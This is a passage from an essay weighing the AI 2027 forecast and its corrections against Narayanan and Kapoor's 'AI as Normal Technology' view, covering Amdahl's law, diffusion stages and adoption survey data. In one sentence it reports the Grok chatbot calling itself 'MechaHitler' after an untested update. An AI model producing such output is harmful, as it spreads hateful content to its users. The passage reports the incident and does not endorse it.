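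The AI Futures Project replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland and his colleagues defend the model's use of an infinite time horizon. A horizon measures the time people need for a task, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, as METR's researchers had also written. If AI reaches that level with finite computing power and research, they argue, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

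They also expand the original argument that longer tasks call for fewer new skills, saying that short tasks mostly take specialised knowledge, which comes in many separate pieces, while very long ones mostly take planning and error correction, which help with everything at once. titotal had argued the reverse, because an amateur following tutorials can often manage a one-week programming job while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience, and because AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The 10 percent rule implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 63 percent as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks, but nobody has measured whether that is true.

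Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because he thinks the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If AI began at 15 seconds, about six doublings below 15 minutes, its first doubling should take 8.4 months, and the curve would reach infinity after 84 months instead of 45. This answers the objection about a nanosecond start but not the one about the required horizon, because from the real start of 15 minutes the curve still passes every possible threshold within 45 months.

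Lifland also tested the 10 percent figure against his own judgement by estimating how hard various jumps in task length are, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less progress than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30 percent. He settled on 8 percent for the later model. With his April starting point and requirement, changing 10 percent to 8 percent lengthens the wait from 37 months to 42.

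Whether the doublings speed up at all matters much more. If every doubling takes the same time, reaching the same requirement takes 73 months, before counting any help from AI in research. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* reports setting the chance of an accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. Lifland replied to such readers that this change would make a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10 percent likely.

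The AI Futures Project conceded that its original case for acceleration was underdeveloped and withdrew one argument, which had counted the shorter delay between training and releasing models as evidence of acceleration. As titotal pointed out, shorter delays make progress look faster from outside than it was inside the labs. The project nevertheless gives acceleration more weight now than before. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland put about 90 percent on it. He also named the shape of the curve as one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with wide disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be.

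Lifland's argument for infinite horizons supports acceleration at some point, and he expects the acceleration to become substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so there is no reliable data for the part of the curve that matters most for his date. This objection can move the Method 1 date by about three years, and neither side can yet show that its view is right.

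### Mistakes in the code, the graph and the RE-Bench step

titotal ran the April model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, a test called *backcasting*. The model put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI, but AI tools obviously hadn't slowed researchers by 40 percent. The wrong result came from the coding error that left out subtracting and adding 1 in the formula for AI speed-ups. Correcting it makes the Method 1 median about nine months later.

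The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the critique, and another $500 to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had led to most of the May 2025 changes. The corrections, together with a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's Method 1 median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The project calls such revisions normal for a young field, which is fair, but most readers of the scenario saw the earlier numbers.

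The corrected code also reproduces past time horizons better with the accelerating curve, but with the constant curve it does worse for the earliest models. Lifland admits that the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication. His team gives these backward runs limited weight because METR's early data come from a different set of very short tasks.

The team publicised the forecast with a graph that showed past AI models as dots, with a curve rising through them towards 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted it with new METR results and noted that these landed on the curve. titotal showed that the curve didn't come from the forecasting model. The graph's label also described each doubling as 15 percent easier than the last, instead of 10 percent, and the graph left out the two earliest models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

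Lifland conceded that the team should have used a real run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly. The team members then found that they had mistakenly applied the 15 percent to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, rather than to each doubling of the horizon. This made the curve steeper in 2025 than a typical run of the model. They argue that they had understated their case, since new results that kept up with the steeper curve were ahead of the real forecast. The argument holds for the speed of progress in 2025, but they acknowledge that it is weak evidence on whether the doublings are getting shorter. No calculation used the graph, so correcting it doesn't change the date.

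titotal's complaint about RE-Bench was that the step did no work. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past scores, but the simulation uses date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves. The curve also needed a guessed ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores of early 2025 and never reached the 1.5 that counts as saturation.

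Lifland defended the guess, arguing that METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and that better ones were clearly possible. Later scores have supported him, with Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 at 1.13, well above that levelling-off point. He basically agreed that the step served no purpose, blamed a lack of time, and dropped it from the later model. He also accepted that the method shortened the doubling time after saturation even in runs where growth was supposed to be steady. Correcting another inconsistency would, if anything, make the date earlier, because the complexity gap is calculated with a doubling time of three months at a point where an accelerating curve would already have made it shorter.

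### Amdahl's law

In computing, *Amdahl's law* says that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job gets only ten times faster.

Newman made this the centre of his original post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), which mainly criticised the forecast of what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. He added up that forecast's medians and found that people working without AI help or extra computing power would need well over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. AI 2027 fits this into about a year by assuming that AI makes research 25, then 250, then 2,000 times faster. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, no more than one hour in a 2,000-hour working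 year could remain at human speed. Newman listed work that might resist automation, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs.

The forecast had anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI with very good judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research, even if the experiments took as long as before. Newman answered that research involves too many different activities for gains in one to make up for delays in all the others, and that good judgement about experiments would probably arrive late.

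The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained that AI 2027 defines each milestone by the AI's weakest skill, so a "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at whatever would otherwise hold the research up. Comments by Kokotajlo and Lifland supported this reading. Newman then withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and instead questioned how long it would take to build an AI that meets such a broad definition.

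But Amdahl's law still applies to the superhuman coder itself, whose definition covers only engineering. Lifland expects algorithmic progress to be 8.5 times faster once it arrives. If faster coding were the only cause, the rest of the research could take up at most 12 percent of the effort. That share could be higher, because Lifland expects the first such system to have a typical researcher's judgement as well, and abundant coding might let researchers work differently. If the speed-up were only threefold, Lifland's gaps would take about 32 calendar months with the corrected formula, rather than 26.

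When titotal removed all the AI research speed-ups from Lifland's April version of Method 2, the median date became about four years later. So the surviving version of the Amdahl's law argument could move the date by months, and by years only if AI sped up research very little.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

Another objection to Method 2 is that people are bad at guessing which skills a job needs. Each time AI closes the known gaps, new ones appear. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but then a computer without it won. Lifland agreed that forecasters should remember the chess example, but thought it had been clearer with earlier benchmarks that an AI with a perfect score would still fall far short of a superhuman coder.

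Newman suggests that a list would miss things because tasks that are easy to turn into a benchmark also tend to be easy to train an AI on, so benchmarks are likely to cover what AI does best. Recent progress has also shown researchers more of what real work involves, so the remaining gap can turn out to be larger than it looked, even as AI improves faster. He admits that he has no measurement to support this. He also appeals to Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law.

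Kokotajlo accepted that the forecast resembles a project plan in some ways, and that people who plan projects usually underestimate how long they will take. Lifland replied that correcting for his own past errors would have led him to forecast an earlier date. Three years earlier, his median for artificial general intelligence had been around 2060, and it had since moved to about 2031, partly because he kept underestimating both benchmark scores and real-world effects. Newman granted that this counted against Hofstadter's law, but he still gave weight to the gap between scores and practical results.

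Unlisted gaps are a good reason for a long upper range, but they don't support any particular date. The model accounts for them only in its "other" row, where Lifland's 80 percent range is 1 to 30 months and FutureSearch's is 2 to 59. Newman proposes watching how quickly AI improves at messy work that can't be scored automatically, and whether the improvement extends beyond coding.

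## How does the normal-technology view get from capability to social effect?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the wait for AI's social effects comes after an AI can do a job, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic forecast how long it will take until an AI can do an engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes four stages in which AI changes a society: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Benchmarks measure only the first stage.

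### The four stages

The scheme comes from diffusion of innovations theory. Narayanan's World Bank slides list an example, a measure of progress and a speed limit for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The "last mile", reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
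| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

*Herding* is the tendency of researchers to crowd around the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but more papers don't necessarily mean more new ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade they have relied on one design, the transformer, despite its known weaknesses. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. Herding is probably the weakest of the speed limits, because language models improved enormously while the transformer had no serious rival. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on it, since they expect slow social effects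 however fast the labs progress.

The *last mile* is the work of turning a method into a product that people can depend on. AI researchers often quote the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for methods but say it has never come close to being true of products. For example, the systems that choose posts for social media feeds use very general machine learning but can still need about a million lines of ordinary code around it. Uplift studies measure progress at this stage by comparing professionals doing realistic work with and without the AI.

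Early adoption takes time because people have to change their routines and learn which mistakes to watch for. Releasing software to everyone on the same day does not shorten this process, so Narayanan and Kapoor want surveys to measure how many hours people use AI and for what, as well as whether they use it.

Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Laws can speed adaptation up. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online transactions, and the use of small drones grew quickly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016.

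On this view, faster research does little to speed up social effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing new methods takes 2 years, products 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 15, for a total of 25. If AI made the research instantaneous, the total would fall only to 23. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole society. The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another and that better AI doesn't shorten the later ones. People who expect fast change reject the second assumption.

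### What a benchmark leaves out

A high score is a poor guide to the later stages partly because a benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the skill it is meant to, as with the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. A benchmark can easily check whether an AI sorts legal requests into the right area of law, since each has a correct answer. A court filing can't be scored that way because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting.

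Forecasts can have the same flaw. Forecasting sites need questions with clear answers, so they define milestones by narrow skills. A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", for example, depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor don't find this forecast surprising, but they don't think it helps predict whether AI will replace professionals.

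Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. For decades, many researchers assumed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation, as in the Turing test, could also automate many kinds of work. Language models can now arguably pass, but they have only weakly met that expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the search for a harder test is to be expected when a benchmark turns out to have left something out, though critics call it "moving the goalposts". Lifland and Jurkovic accept much of this, which is why their list includes a feedback-loop gap.

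The other reason is the *capability–reliability gap*, the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what it does every time. Suppose an AI agent books a trip in 20 steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it books the whole trip without a mistake about 36 percent of the time. To raise that to 99 percent, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

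High reliability is also slow to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a failure. That means 300 attempts for a failure rate of one in a hundred and 3 million for one in a million. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't distinguish a system that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a million, although the difference could decide whether a hospital buys it. Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined other researchers in urging developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

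### Why AI has to learn on the job

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing methods as a *ladder of generality*. Each higher rung reduces the effort programmers need to make a computer do something new. Machine learning, for example, let them supply examples instead of working out the logic of each task. Large language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the ladder ends with an AI that does everything without any product development, partly because researchers have misjudged the ladder's height before. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that product development has become easier only in some fields, such as translation and games, and not where errors have serious consequences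 and developers can't simulate the work.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving car as its main example. Like the game-playing system AlphaZero, a self-driving car improves by acting and learning from the data its actions produce. According to Second Thoughts, AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after only three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to drive on real roads, and safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Some problems appeared only in use, as when Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot reserved for idle vehicles and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

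Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies that hurried the loop did worse. Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay treats haste as the cause of these failures, but it compares only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, was still in business.

The essay extends the argument from cars to most valuable work. In his slides, Narayanan writes "Learning from the internet is over", meaning that AI must now learn by doing. Much of the knowledge in an organisation exists only in its employees' habits, and privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep a lot of the rest from AI companies. Developers may therefore have to repeat the loop in every industry, and sometimes in every organisation. An AI would probably need experiments on people to discover something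 new about drugs or economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think societies will or should allow those experiments to expand quickly.

Epic's sepsis tool shows what can go wrong when developers rely on their own checks. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. This input predicted sepsis well in past records because the doctor had already noticed the illness, but it was useless for warning a doctor who hadn't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such mistakes are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs, which gives hospitals a good reason to adopt them slowly.

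Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of *predictive optimisation*, in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or future, such as whether they will commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most of the systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields diffusion runs decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. Another possible explanation is that transformers predict outcomes such as crime no better than simple formulas do. In that case nobody would have a reason to switch, and the old methods wouldn't be evidence of slow adoption.

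Factory electrification followed the same loop, even though the dynamos were safe enough to use. Owners could find the right layouts and working methods only by experimenting, in one industry after another. These changes gave workers more autonomy.

These cases are strongest for work that is dangerous or happens inside a particular organisation, and weakest for writing software, where an AI can run its code thousands of times without hurting anyone. Coding is also the skill that the AI 2027 scenario needs first. Second Thoughts gives three replies that believers in fast change might make. An AI that became superhuman at coding might have general skills that transfer to other work. A flexible enough AI might also fit into existing workplaces, whereas owners had to rebuild factories around electric motors. And if established firms were slow to adopt AI, less cautious competitors could take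 their customers.

### Why "decades" and no probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history. The loop between new products and their use took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect the same of AI unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. They don't say when that period began. If it began with ChatGPT in late 2022 and lasted forty years, as it did for electricity, the large productivity gains would arrive around 2062, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this calculation themselves.

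"AI as Normal Technology" is skeptical of numerical probabilities about AI in general. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar cases, as car insurers do, or with an exact model, as poker players do. It says AI risk has neither, so published estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude.

This leaves "AI as Normal Technology" in a slightly awkward position. It claims to describe the median outcome, which is a statement about probability. It also uses past technologies as comparable cases for the speed of AI, after denying that comparable cases exist for its risks. A possible reply is that history supports a rough word like "decades" but not a figure like 17 percent by 2031. That seems fair, but readers still can't tell how unlikely very large effects in 2033 would be on this view.

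Pressed for details by the team behind AI 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will be much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the opposing view, because choices by people and governments could lead to very different futures, including one like AI 2027.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also don't treat news about AI models as evidence for or against their view. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged. They replied that these new readers might have misunderstood the thesis, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. A May 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, was subtitled "There is no capability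 threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

Part of the reason is economic. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to work that machines don't do yet. An AI that could do every valuable task of 2025 might still leave people with plenty to do in 2045. Narayanan's slides use radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says no identified ability at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain this. He suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

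### Could anything refute it?

The normal-technology thesis may look impossible to refute, because it is compatible with both a disappointing model and a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor add to this suspicion by calling it "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything a human can do, only better, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left, and if it can't, it is almost a tautology that some will. The blogger sees no reason why AI couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train AI on the recordings.

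Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that the argument reduces to this, because even an AI that could do everything would still affect society only through products, adoption and legal change. But theahura's point is still a problem for them, because an AI that could do any human job could also do much of the work of building products and reorganising companies. The later stages would then no longer be independent of capability.

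The view is also hard to test because "AI as Normal Technology" calls it as much a prescription as a prediction. If AI spread quickly and with little supervision, a defender of the view could say that people had made the wrong choice rather than that the forecast was wrong.

*AI as Normal Technology* names some outcomes that would count against its view. Besides its prediction about forecasting elections, it predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple software, at persuading people to act against their own interests. Its reason is that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and that people are already close to the best possible performance. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay with almost the same title as theahura's, treats these as empirical predictions that events could falsify.

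Any test would need an agreed team, set of tools and margin, or a win for AI would be easy to dispute. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI would improve both sides of the comparison. They also admit that they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

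Fast adoption in high-stakes work would be more direct evidence. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had seen no examples of it, even where no regulation stood in the way, and that the speed of adoption would remain a key measure. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform a field. If agents reached those capabilities, they wrote, their claims about non-technical barriers would face a much harder test.

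Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for one laboratory result, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. They don't expect it to overcome the barriers outside the lab, but they say in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

The normal-technology thesis can be refuted, but mostly by real-world effects. It would be false if AI agents were practising law and running hospital wards without supervision by 2030. An ordinary-looking 2030 would be much weaker evidence for it, because that would also fit many forecasts in which sudden change comes later.

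### How the position has changed

The September 2025 guide reduces the thesis to a claim about cause and effect. There is a long causal chain between an increase in AI capability and its effects on society, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who accepts this picture holds the normal-technology view, whatever specific effects they expect.

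"AI as Normal Technology" also separates its economic argument from its safety argument. A reader could accept that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion but doubt that people can easily keep AI under control, or the reverse.

The guide adds that gains are modest partly because earlier software has already sped up the parts of office work that were easiest to speed up, so the parts that AI improves are often not what holds the work back. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast, which they had dismissed as a cognitive bias, has a real cause. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and websites multiplied, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone at once, and each person has to keep deciding whether to use them. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically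 faster.

By July 2026 the exception for self-improvement had moved from a footnote to the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

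In November 2026 the two founded a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
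3. Institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.
4. Society needs many kinds of defence against AI risks. Alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of them, and resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover, is the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with two other positions. They say that many heads of AI companies take AI's potential seriously but often ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the bottlenecks clearly but want to preserve them. They give the example of people who resist self-driving cars although the cars are safer than human drivers.

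Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their position with medicine. If someone claims that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic can answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but they also want to ask how to speed up drug testing, for instance by doing more of it on computers.

This is a change of emphasis, since the original essay already recommended training workers and opening up public data to help AI spread. In April 2025 the bottlenecks were mainly a reason to expect slow change, but STABL now aims to remove some of them. The more it succeeds, the less reliable the slow spread of electricity becomes as a guide to how fast AI will spread.

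The founders also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. The first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay covered in only a few sentences. They see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, though their evidence comes from a small number of early tests. If they are right, Lifland and Jurkovic's fixed allowance for vague, unscored work is too small, and the shortfall grows as scores rise.

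## How fast is AI adopted, and whose adoption matters?

*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that AI will take decades to change society, on the assumption that ordinary people and organisations set the pace. In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people who see fast adoption are confusing access with use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains slow uptake differently, arguing that AI still can't do most of the work.

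### Alexander: the boldest users set the pace

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, such as the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis tool and the agencies that predict crime with simple formulas. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a prediction tool had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the software and train its doctors. A doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a treatment plan can type the plan in and ask. So people now adopt AI without going through their institutions, and often against company policy.

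Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62 percent of programmers used AI to help them code and another 14 percent planned to. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Alexander predicts that none of these figures will ever be lower.

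He also doubts that caution keeps people from using unreliable AI. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI matters mostly through its use by AI companies, governments and militaries. Alexander says AI companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use their own latest models. For governments, he cites a survey in which 51 percent of employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, he cites $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. He concedes that factories and robots face more barriers.

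This claim is about a few organisations, so national averages can't refute it. It is also compatible with a forecast that adoption across the whole economy will take decades, unless what happens in those organisations speeds up adoption elsewhere.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: deployment is not diffusion

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that how much people use AI, and what they use it for, matters more than whether they have access to it.

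The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a survey from August 2024, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). Because most of them used it rarely, it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours at each end of the range, so the estimate amounts to a 25 percent gain in each hour that AI assists.

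Alexander objects that time spent is a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from one session with a chatbot. This is a fair point about power, since a single piece of advice can change a lot, but a weaker one about productivity. An accountant who uses AI for ten minutes a week can't get much more done, however well it works.

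Narayanan and Kapoor also question what the high figures measure. An American Medical Association survey reported that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Alexander's figure for "clinical decision-making" is much higher, at 76 percent, so the two surveys almost certainly measured different things.

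Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. They point out that social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless until your friends join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users a year later, as if it had already attracted most of the curious early users. This last point has held up poorly, since OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

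"Thinking" models reason at length before answering and do much better on hard problems. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. According to numbers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that figure was for free users only, and the share among Plus subscribers was 7 percent. The correction makes little difference, because if a tenth of users paid and all of them behaved like Plus subscribers, the overall share would still have been below 2 percent.

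### Where the measures stand in 2026

Use of thinking models jumped in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. According to Altman, the share using them rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus users. Users hadn't learned anything new, so at least part of the earlier low use had come from a badly designed menu. In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the automatic choice from free users and those on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The withdrawal suggests that most people didn't want to wait for slower answers. By August 2026 free users could decide for themselves again, by tapping a "Think" button for harder questions, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains.

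AI agents are now the more advanced tool, and a similarly small share of people use them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had roughly 8 million weekly users in mid-July by the company's own count (The Next Web, 2026). That is about two thirds of one percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. But the number was growing very fast, up from 5 million at the end of May.

For work, the best current figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly American survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The table combines results from St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

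| Measure, US adults aged 18 to 64 | 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Alexander was right that the numbers would rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. If people who use AI work the same hours as everyone else, a weekly user in a 40-hour job had AI's help for about 5.8 hours a week in 2024 and 6.4 in 2026.

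The time AI saves per assisted hour didn't rise either. Dividing the last row of the table by the one above gives about 23 minutes in 2024 and 21 in 2026, although the models had become much better. People reported these hours from memory, and newer users may be less practised, so the small fall isn't meaningful. It is harder to explain the lack of a rise this way, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

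When AI will assist half of all work hours depends on how one extends the trend. If the share grows in a straight line through the two figures, it reaches half in the late 2050s, but if it grows by the same percentage each year, it reaches half in the mid-2030s. Two data points aren't enough to show which kind of growth is happening, and only the straight-line estimate resembles the normal-technology forecast.

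### Patel: slow uptake as missing skill

Dwarkesh Patel thinks both sides are wrong to blame habits and institutions for slow adoption. A heading in his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reads "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse).

Patel compares adopting AI to hiring. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is costly. An AI that really worked like a person would be easier to take on, because it could read the company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself the company could run as many as it liked. Patel also cites the writer Steven Byrnes, who says that human-level AI would fit into an economy immediately, as skilled immigrants do. Since companies haven't taken on AI in this way, Patel concludes that the models must lack something.

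Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said this would be easy to train for. Patel argues that a human assistant picks it up from a few corrections, so an employer doesn't need a special training process for each such task, or a new one for the next lab with different slides. He adds that AI companies spend heavily to train models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn these at work.

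Patel attributes slow adoption to a limitation of the models that benchmarks fail to measure. Benchmarks mostly test a model on a self-contained task, so they don't show whether it gets better at a job over six months. On his view, companies are waiting for labs to build models that can learn this way. Patel expects human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, which is slower than AI 2027 forecasts, but he then expects AI to spread through companies much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think possible.

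Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that AI might not need to learn as efficiently as a person. Tens of thousands of copies could each gather experience at work and pool it, and so learn a job faster than a human does. He admitted that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, because a thousand copies can't each fight a different war.

### Do people with the same AI use it equally?

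Comparing people who have the same models is one test of Patel's claim. If missing ability were the whole explanation, those doing similar work should get similar use out of the models. But the St. Louis Fed column reports that some workers use AI for many more tasks than others in similar jobs, and that age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their work. Adoption is also shallow, as fewer than 3 percent of job tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them.

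Companies differ in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the 10 percent of its business customers that use AI most produced 8.3 times as much AI output per active user in June 2026 as firms in the middle of the range, up from 2.6 times in January. All these firms had access to the same models. Agents produce far more text than chatbots, though, so this overstates the difference in useful work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, link differences in AI use within and between the United States and European countries to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

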